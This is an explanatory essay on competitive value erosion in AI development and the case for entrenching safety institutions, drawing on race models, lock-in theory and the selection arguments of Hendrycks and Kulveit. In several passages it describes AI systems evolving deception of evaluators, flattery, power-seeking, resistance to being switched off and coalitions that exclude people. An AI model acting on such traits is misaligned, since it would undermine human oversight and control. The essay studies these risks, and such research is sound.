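# Competitive value erosion and the case for entrenching AI safety institutions

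## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Competitive value erosion is the gradual loss of things people value because competitors who give those things up gain power over those who do not. Researchers in AI governance use the idea to explain how companies and governments that would all prefer to build AI carefully can end up building it carelessly. Some also conclude that a few AI safety institutions should be hard to repeal, because competition by itself might reduce the choices people have in the future, and a durable rule could then preserve more choices than it removes. This conclusion is contentious because making an institution hard to repeal takes a choice away from later people who disagree with it.

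### Who competes, and what could restrain them

The leading developers of advanced AI are companies, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot). Governments compete too, especially the United States and China, because both expect AI to bring wealth and military strength. Theorists also count AI systems as possible competitors, assuming that some will one day hold resources and act with little supervision. Many people in this race worry about where it leads. According to the introduction to *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, an interview with a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, they continue because they fear that less careful rivals would build the same thing at about the same time.

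An AI safety institution is a standing arrangement that limits how people build or use AI in order to prevent serious harm. It may be a regulator that inspects laboratories, a licensing law that requires a permit to train the most powerful models, or a treaty body. Dafoe's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, written in 2022, cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, and the World Trade Organization as precedents for outside bodies that verify compliance and rule on breaches. Dafoe also recalls the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed agency that would have controlled nuclear materials directly, but concedes that such powers are far from present geopolitical realities. The most speculative kind of institution is an AI system that enforces a rule itself.

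### Value erosion

The term "competitive value erosion" comes from *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020). Dafoe starts from a familiar worry about safety: if developers believe that the winner of a race will take everything, each has a strong incentive to cut corners, because care takes time. He then points out that the same mechanism applies to any value that trades off against performance in an intense contest, since decision-makers have a reason to sacrifice it.

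Dafoe suggested that global economic competition may already be eroding non-monopolistic markets, privacy and relative equality. The handbook chapter gives the example of talking points that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for an appearance before the US Congress. His planned reply to the proposal that the government break up the company was that doing so would undermine a "key asset for America" and strengthen Chinese companies. The implication is that Americans should give up some competition in their home market to compete better with China.

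Dafoe wrote that competition could, in the long run, spread "forms of life (countries, companies, autonomous AIs) which lock-in bad values". The definition therefore covers both people sacrificing a value under pressure and that sacrifice later becoming permanent. The first can happen without the second. For example, people could give up privacy under pressure and later regain it.

Competition can erode values without anyone intending it. Dafoe classes this erosion as a structural risk, meaning a harm that arises from the situation in which people act. In cases of misuse or accident, by contrast, a particular person could have prevented the harm with better motives or more skill. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast offensive warfare and climate change, and it is hard to name an individual who should have acted differently. Appeals to the conscience of one company or one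 minister are unlikely to be enough to prevent harms like these, which is why the discussion turns to institutions.

### Where the idea came from

Dafoe credits earlier writers, and the oldest work cited is *The Future of Human Evolution* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004). Bostrom disputes the assumption that evolution tends towards better forms of life, and imagines a time when people can copy their minds into software. In one scenario, these uploaded minds hand more and more of their functions to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Minds that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. In another scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend their whole existence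 on repetitive labour, because humour, friendship and art no longer help anyone to compete.

Bostrom called the agents who keep consciousness and such pastimes "eudaemonic". Even if their numbers did not fall, they might still lose by holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. A single country that gave up some productivity to protect eudaemonic life would fall behind countries that did not, and selection would resume between countries. The argument was conditional, since Bostrom saw no strong reason to believe or to doubt that evolution is heading towards such outcomes by default.

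The blogger Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much wider readership with *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which names uncoordinated competition after a devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. The essay centres on the multipolar trap, a contest in which anyone can get ahead by sacrificing some further value, so everyone must sacrifice it or lose. In one example, rats live on a crowded island, and a sect that gives up art to spend more time finding food survives a little better in each generation, until no rat makes art. Alexander's proposed escape is a "Gardener" over the whole universe that would optimise for human values, though he admits that perfect coordination from above risks producing a Stalin. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, identifies the Gardener with Bostrom's singleton and concludes that Alexander is willing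 to run that risk, at least to a substantial degree. Dafoe does not call for such a ruler, and treats value erosion as a side effect of competition that global institutions could in principle govern, though with difficulty.

### Lock-in, persistence and entrenchment

Both the fear of competition and the fear of a Gardener are fears of lock-in. The most careful definition is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which they take to mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) A feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in at a given time if two conditions hold:

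- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability.

Human extinction meets the definition. So would space settlement by independent groups that scattered too widely for anyone ever to coordinate them again. The paper's main concern is global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

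Finnveden and colleagues' definition differs from that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. If a society put AI systems in charge and designed them to dislike a certain reform, the systems would have the power to carry it out but never would. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in only in terms of probabilities. They acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains willing to change its mind.

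William MacAskill, a philosopher who has written widely about the long-term future, calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he explains that the word suggests a state from which nobody can escape, whereas in some of the central cases rulers could change course but do not. It also suggests that nothing changes afterwards. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI, the winner's system of government might change dramatically over the centuries, but which country won would still have shaped what followed. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence, since "notable" and "significant" are matters of degree. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily not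 have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably alter how good the future is.

Something can last a long time without locking much in. Formation Research's *What is lock-in* defines lock-in more broadly, as the stability of some feature of the world over a long period, and accepts that the Great Wall of China and the pyramids of Giza then qualify. The definition by Finnveden and colleagues excludes the pyramids, because their long survival has hardly reduced the range of possible futures. Similarly, a licensing law may last a century and lock in very little if it could realistically have been repealed at any time.

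To entrench a rule is to make it harder to change than ordinary rules, and lock-in is one possible result. A rule can be entrenched by law, as when a constitution requires a supermajority for amendment, or by the distribution of power, as when the rule's supporters hold most of the weapons. It can also be entrenched by technology, and MacAskill describes how that might work after the arrival of AGI. A dominant power would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. It would give that AGI authority over the military and police, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the system in several places and occasionally reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place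 of the Supreme Court.

Entrenchment that fails or lasts only a few years locks in nothing. Lock-in can also occur without entrenchment, most obviously through extinction and perhaps through unregulated competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson describes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values could take over the world, or decentralised competition in a stable environment could make the fittest values the most common. The case for entrenching safety institutions depends on taking the second possibility seriously.

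### The argument step by step

1. Unrestrained competition among firms, states and AI agents selects against safety and humane values.
2. The loss is hard to reverse.
3. Only durable enforcement prevents it.
4. Enforcement can be narrow enough to leave open more futures than it closes.
5. Therefore some entrenchment protects option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more.

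The claim about selection comes from Bostrom and Dafoe. It concerns who gains power, so it can be true even if every competitor starts out with decent motives. Bostrom's paper also suggests that the loss might be permanent, because agents devoted to growth would spread through space and claim unowned resources, and the eudaemonic agents might never get another chance to claim them.

The third step depends mostly on the words "only" and "durable." A rule that binds only some competitors leaves the others free to overtake them, which is why Bostrom thinks a merely local power cannot control evolution. A rule that expires while the pressure continues postpones the loss but doesn't prevent it.

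Bostrom held that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbs its inhabitants' lives and leaves room for novelty and experiment. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code with some provision for its own enforcement. It could tax harmful practices and subsidise valuable ones where a ban would cost too much. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that can be changed only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Advocates of a safety floor propose something smaller, a rule that forbids a short list of catastrophic acts and leaves other aims open.

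The conclusion has been around for some years. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he named the "lock-in paradox." Finnveden and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent.

The argument compares a future narrowed by a rule with one narrowed by competition. If the premises are right, a fully open future is not available. Each premise is necessary. If societies could easily recover lost values, they could let competition run and repair the damage afterwards. If custom or short-term agreements were enough to restrain competitors, nobody would need to entrench anything. And if enforcement always became broad, it might close off as many futures as the competition it replaced. Even if all the premises hold,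 the argument supports some entrenchment but doesn't settle which rules deserve it, who should hold the power to enforce them, or for how long.

The objection to this reasoning is that it would let today's institutions hold control indefinitely, because the threat of competition that justifies their control never ends. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under central powers able to regulate competition than under competition itself, and he suspects that many who favour such powers want to lock in present values.

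## How competition can select against widely held values

The claim that unrestrained competition selects against safety and humane values covers three processes that are easily confused. First, competitors put pressure on each other's conduct, as when every laboratory shortens its safety tests because its rivals have shortened theirs. Second, careless competitors gain resources faster than careful ones and come to hold most of them, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Third, developers build each generation of AI to compete better than the one before and drop whatever gets in the way. These processes run at different speeds and respond to different remedies. For example, an agreement to keep tests long might work among laboratories that all dislike the race but do nothing about a competitor that cares only about growing.

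### Pressure on conduct

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

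Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

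In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if both teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at that level if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

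*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms expect enormous value from being first to build AGI, but they accept that it might cause a catastrophe. Spending more on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays a firm's arrival at AGI, which reduces its chance of being first.

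If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a 2026 account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out will suffer from any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. They may also want regulation for commercial reasons, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

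The policy results are less obvious. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also make it safer, since firms spend part of the extra on safety. Above the critical size they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The other levers are:

- mergers, or other ways of reducing the number of firms;
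- devices that let a firm commit itself credibly to slower and safer work, to which its rivals should respond by slowing down too;
- a publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed, which could also make private competitors more cautious.

The finding about the number of firms depends on how the race is modeled. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who each choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless.

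Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives each laboratory its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed stock, and again finds that more competitors make matters worse. Two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50% and face a 75% chance. Gan attributes the haste to each laboratory bearing only part of the danger that its speed adds, and to each being able to improve its odds of commercial leadership at the others' expense. Acting together, the laboratories would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 points, 7.5 of which are due to the contest for leadership.

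Under a common rule, Gan's three laboratories would spend 69 months instead of 18 on the last stretch of development, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose a 50% research share. The result also requires that delay make AI safer. If safety research produced no new knowledge during the delay, the laboratories would not slow down, with or without a common rule.

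Requiring laboratories to spend more on safety helps less than one might expect, because they offset part of the gain by racing faster. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%.

Gan is also less hopeful that one firm can set an example. With the baseline numbers, rivals don't react to a small slowdown by one laboratory, and if the prize were smaller, they would speed up. A larger slowdown leads them to slow down too, but only partly.

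Researchers disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would frighten competitors into stopping. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which it would not. Everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Gan reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model of a race between two firms, low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out. In both models, people who all fear a disaster can still act in ways that risk it. Neither model measures how strong the pressure is in a real industry, because that depends on the size of the prize and on what each firm believes about its own share of the risk.

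### Differential growth

In a race model, the same teams behave worse under pressure. With differential growth, every competitor can go on behaving exactly as before while the mix of competitors changes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the requirements from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ in some trait.
- Retention, or inheritance: later versions resemble earlier ones.
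- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Companies can meet these conditions too, since none of them requires genes. They do so if some test their products for longer than others, if they keep their testing habits as they expand or pass them on to imitators, and if those with shorter tests grow faster. Selection stops if any condition fails. For instance, if each company chose its testing policy each year by tossing a coin, the faster growth of companies with shorter tests wouldn't make short tests more common.

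How long this might take depends on the gap in growth rates. If careful actors start with 99% of all resources and careless actors with 1%, and the careful actors' continuous growth rate is lower by d per year, then after t years the ratio of careful to careless resources is 99 × e^(−dt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The two groups reach parity when this ratio is 1, after ln(99)/d years. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, that takes about 230 years if d = 0.02 and about 23 years if d = 0.2. After twice that time, careful actors hold 1%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real industry.

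The early losses would be easy to miss. The careful share, s, falls at a rate of d × s × (1 − s), which is small when almost everyone is careful. With d = 0.2, careful actors lose about 0.2 percentage points of share in the first year, but about 5 points a year around parity. They may also be getting richer throughout. If careful actors grow at 3% a year and careless actors at 5%, careful actors have almost a thousand times their original wealth by the time the others catch up. A bigger initial lead delays parity surprisingly little. If careless actors began with one part in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, parity at d = 0.2 would come after about 35 years.

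The outcome therefore depends on d, and cheap copying of AI could raise it. A company that relies on people can expand only as fast as it can hire and train them, and raising and educating a new adult takes around twenty years. A company that relies on AI can spend its profits on computers to run more copies of a system it already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's.

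Careful actors can copy AI too, so copying alone favours nobody, but it widens the gap in growth rates, d, if care reduces growth by a fixed fraction. If care reduces an actor's growth rate by a tenth and careless actors grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, d is 0.02. If copying lets careless actors grow at a rate of 2 a year, which multiplies their resources about sevenfold annually, d is 0.2, and a process that would have taken more than two centuries takes a little over two decades. Faster copying would not have this effect if care required only a one-time effort, such as developing a safety test that every later copy could use.

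### What agreement can and cannot cure

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go badly, and thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* conflates them. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. In Carlsmith's example, several parties race to settle the universe, and each burns vast resources to reach the galaxies before the others. All would prefer to travel more slowly and waste less. An arms race has the same structure. An agreement solves the problem if the parties can trust each other to keep it, and nobody has a reason to oppose one because nobody wanted the waste. The AI race models are mostly about this kind of competition. Gan's common rule, for instance, is the one that maximises the laboratories' own joint payoff.

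Competition can erode even widely shared values if the strategy-stealing assumption fails. This assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. It takes its name from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips can gather resources, fight and bargain exactly as the AI does. They differ only at the end, when the utilitarian creates happy lives and the AI makes paperclips.

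A power-maximising agent might break this symmetry, because it values growth, resources or power for their own sake. (Carlsmith called such agents "locusts" but later regretted the term because it suggests vermin.) Having reached a galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker wouldn't do that, because the galaxy is what they travelled for. Those two could agree to slow down, but they have nothing to offer the power-maximising agent in exchange for slowing down, since it doesn't count the burning as a loss.

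It is uncertain whether waste would really buy speed. Some people expect that all the settlers would reach much the same top speed and that a settled galaxy would be easy to defend, which would leave the power-maximising agent with little advantage. Carlsmith is wary of anyone's confidence about how wars in space would go, and lists several other ways in which the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals are willing to.
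- The most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation, tyranny or extra risk, which a good agent counts as a cost and its rival does not.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans.
- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value saves the expense of keeping their values stable.
- Some values may be easier than others to persuade people of.
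- An agent that never stops to reflect may move faster, even if it is making mistakes by its own standards.

This can matter even if nobody builds a pure power-maximising agent. Carlsmith expects agents that come to value useful means, such as money or influence, for their own sake to gain a little on those that do not. In the growth example, d would then stay above zero unless careful actors gave up some of what made them careful. An agreement among careful actors could keep them from wasting resources on competing with each other, but it would not bind a competitor that gains from refusing to join. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways, though there are also reasons to expect good values to compete successfully.

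### The design of successors

AI strengthens a process that was weak in older kinds of competition, because people design the competitors and can redesign them quickly. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended goals along with limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things that are illegal, so it will tend to perform better. Rivals copy what works, so the looser rule spreads. Once AI systems design their successors, people have even less influence over what those successors are like.

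Hendrycks calls the traits that win in this way "selfish", meaning that they spread an AI system at the expense of others, without implying any intention. If one system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, the company will probably keep the entangled one, whether or not anybody planned it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors whose inner workings are harder to interpret, which gives people the performance they wanted but takes away some of their control.

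Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that this has begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a program from the 2010s, taught itself chess by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned, some of which were discovered only after release. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. However, this history supports a narrower claim than Hendrycks's. Developers gave up a property that makes AI easier to control, but it doesn't follow that they will favour deceptive or power-seeking systems, which many customers would pay to avoid.

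Whether competition selects against widely held values depends largely on whether buyers can tell good behaviour from a good imitation of it. An AI system can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful. If people reward a system for answers they believe to be true, they will also reward it for sharing their mistakes. Buyers with good tests would select for honesty, but those with poor tests might select for flattery or concealment even while trying to avoid them. Hendrycks also assumes that there are many different AI systems and strong competition between them. A trustworthy developer that dominated the market could prevent this kind of selection, though Hendrycks considers that highly improbable. Unprecedented global coordination could also prevent it.

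How fast this would happen is also speculative. Hendrycks writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, because software can copy and modify itself far faster than people can raise children. Each generation might differ from the last by only a small edit, and it would have to compete for customers or resources before selection could act on it.

### Firms, culture and states

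*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and buy things, but mostly because these systems need people to function. If AI does the work instead, that need disappears, and people could lose their influence even if no AI system plots against them.

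A firm that insists on close human oversight has to compete with firms that let AI choose investments and suppliers, and it may have to follow them or lose its market. Firms and workers then have less reason to invest in skills that AI will soon replace, which makes replacement more attractive. Kulveit and colleagues put wages and other payments for labour at about 60% of US output, and consumer spending at about 70%. People influence what is produced through what they buy, and most of them rely on work for the money to buy it. If AI replaces their labour, total output could rise enormously while a shrinking share of it goes to anything people want.

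In culture, ideas and practices compete. Until now they have needed human hosts, which limited how harmful they could become, because an ideology that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create, select and pass on cultural material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes presented itself as a volatile and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread from one generation of AI to the next partly because machines reproduce it easily.

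States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, since their rulers need less from the population and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. AI could reduce this dependence further by supplying revenue, administration and security together. A government with firm control of an automated force would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd. Even a government that saw the danger might adopt these systems for fear of falling behind other countries.

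Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to restrain another may just move the problem elsewhere. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments from AI profits. People would still have an income, but they would rely on the state for it, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence law and public opinion.

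*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two scenarios in which people gradually lose power, identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that progress in AI continues without interruption while this happens. The accounts depend heavily on this assumption, because as long as companies and governments still need many people for tasks that AI can't do, those people can bargain, strike or refuse orders.

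People could also stop working without their values losing influence. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. In the same way, people might own highly competitive AI workers and have them pursue human aims. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this arrangement would last. Ownership and voting rights depend on institutions that have so far needed people's labour and cooperation, and no society has tested whether those rights would survive without that need.

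## Whether good values must lose

Several theorists doubt that competition has to select against safety and humane values. Some think good agents can compete as hard as anyone else, and others think competition created good values. The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to change people's values and is mostly willing to accept that.

### Competing now and spending later

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption relies on good agents being able to postpone what they value until a contest is over. Carl Shulman has estimated how much they would lose by postponing it in an extreme case, a race to settle the universe. He imagines two civilisations that begin expanding near each other at the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the other is a power-maximising agent that only wants to spread as fast as possible.

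Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes. Each probe would need an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add one part in a billion to that data, and much less to the probe's mass. Shulman guesses that it would slow travel by about a trillionth. By the time the power-maximising civilisation had covered 10 billion light-years, the other would be 0.01 light-years behind.

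Even a handicap this small would decide an endless race, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light-years. Shulman expects the happier civilisation to burn resources for speed too, as long as doing so wins it enough new systems to justify it, and to stop as the unclaimed systems run out. If the two civilisations then split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the happier one had taken everything.

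An online exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, returns to wasteful racing, in which an agent that copies its rivals may keep its share while the total shrinks. The reply was that most of the actors could negotiate, since strongly power-maximising values seem unlikely.

A more serious limit is that acting on some values can't be postponed until the race is over. A civilisation can create happy lives later, but a laboratory can't go back and test a system properly once it has caused a catastrophe. Shulman's argument is therefore weakest for safety, the value most at stake in the race to build AI.

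### Successors that keep their makers' values

Postponement also requires that whoever collects the winnings still wants to spend them as planned. Hanson objected to Shulman that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct errors, so random mutation is far easier to prevent in software than in animals. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that death has always limited how long any set of values could last, and that digital minds would not age. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly and pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

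Storing a goal is easier than making sure a system still pursues it after redesigning itself many times. If each redesign has an independent 0.1% chance of losing the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns. Careful checking could improve those odds, but it takes time, and a competitor that would accept any powerful successor can skip it.

Faithful copying also makes selection more effective. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system gets, which Harris calls its fitness. Fitness need not rise in the model, and can fall towards zero. But if it has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of descendants identical to itself, fitness converges on the highest level that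 any reachable design can achieve. Locking would thus help a good system keep its values, but would also help whichever traits people reward to take over. If deceiving human evaluators earns a system computing power beyond what its real ability earns, both ability and deception evolve. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgement.

Some early evidence suggests that AI systems keep their stated values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) ran 54 experiments in which six language models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models and remained stable even in a run of 101 rewrites. However, Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and rewriting a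 prompt is a much smaller change than designing a new model.

Values can also affect how well a system performs. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) compares coding agents given one of four sets of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory with agents given no values or a placebo text of similar length. Across six tasks, the values raised some scores and lowered others. A good agent may therefore start with an advantage or a handicap, depending on which values it has.

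### Competition as a source of good values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that human values are a product of hard competition. He disputed the suggestion, in Scott Alexander's story of the rats who give up art, that competition makes everyone alike. His counterexample is plankton, which compete fiercely in a mostly uniform ocean without any one species replacing all the others. One reason is that energy spent on one ability is not available for another, which encourages specialisation. Another is frequency-dependent selection: when a species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it, and its advantage shrinks.

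In Millidge's account, people are kind because a group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight each other. Evolution therefore favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. It also favoured play and curiosity, which help animals explore. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, justice and liberalism. Millidge doubts that anything as good would have emerged without competition, since creatures under no pressure mostly drift at random.

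The argument depends on conditions that Millidge sets out, and AI could break several of them:

- **Roughly equal power.** An agent that is stronger than any one rival still has to fear a coalition. An agent that is stronger than all its rivals together does not.
- **Gains from trade.** People want many different things at different times. An AI that only wants paperclips and an AI that only wants staplers have less to offer each other.
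- **Repeated dealings and reputation.** Agents need to meet again and remember who cheated. AI systems that can merge with each other might not remain separate parties at all.
- **Limited computation.** "Do not steal" is a useful rule for people who can't work out exactly when stealing would pay. An AI that could work it out might cooperate indefinitely without valuing cooperation.

A simple game shows why equal power matters. Suppose two parties each get 3 points a round if they cooperate. A party that cheats gets 5 points that round, but its victim then refuses to cooperate again, and both get 1 point in every later round. If each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another, cheating earns no more on average than cooperating. Now suppose the victim is too weak to refuse, so the cheater can take 5 points every round. Cheating then earns more than cooperating, however long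 the game lasts.

Readers of the talk made a similar point about how people treat other species. Human kindness evolved mainly among beings of similar power, and other animals have benefited little from it. AI systems could likewise develop trust and form coalitions among themselves while excluding people. Companies already have reputations and keep agreements, but few people would think a world containing only companies was worth having.

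At Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete, a questioner said that markets reward firms for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A market could run well on trade between unconscious agents, one collecting staples and another paper clips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that competition has lowered the cost of more and more products and favoured true or useful ideas, but that this could reverse once economies and cultures no longer need human participation.

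### Whether slow growers can keep what they hold

Careless actors may grow faster but still be unable to take what careful actors already have. Growth also has to stop when nothing is left to claim. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that careful actors start with 99% of all resources, and that everything has an owner after 100 years. If the gap in growth rates is 0.02 a year, careful actors still hold about 93% at that point, and they can keep it if defence takes few resources. If the gap is 0.2, they hold almost nothing.

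One commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. The commenter reasoned that objects in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can devote a small fraction of its resources to defence and force an attacker to use far more. On that view, letting power-maximising agents compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by roughly 20%, assuming that nearly all of the value is lost if attack has the advantage and nearly none otherwise.

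These figures are personal opinions, and the same discussion includes reasons to doubt them. The most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. An attacker might also be able to set off a chain reaction such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread outwards and destroy whatever it reached. One guess put the chance that an advanced civilisation could cause it at around 40%. Easy defence would also have drawbacks. If the first to arrive keeps everything, there is more pressure to launch early, and nobody could force settlers to stop if they created suffering on a vast scale.

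Being able to defend territory easily would do little to protect a company, because a careful laboratory can lose its customers to a faster one without anyone attacking it.

### What a power-maximising world might contain

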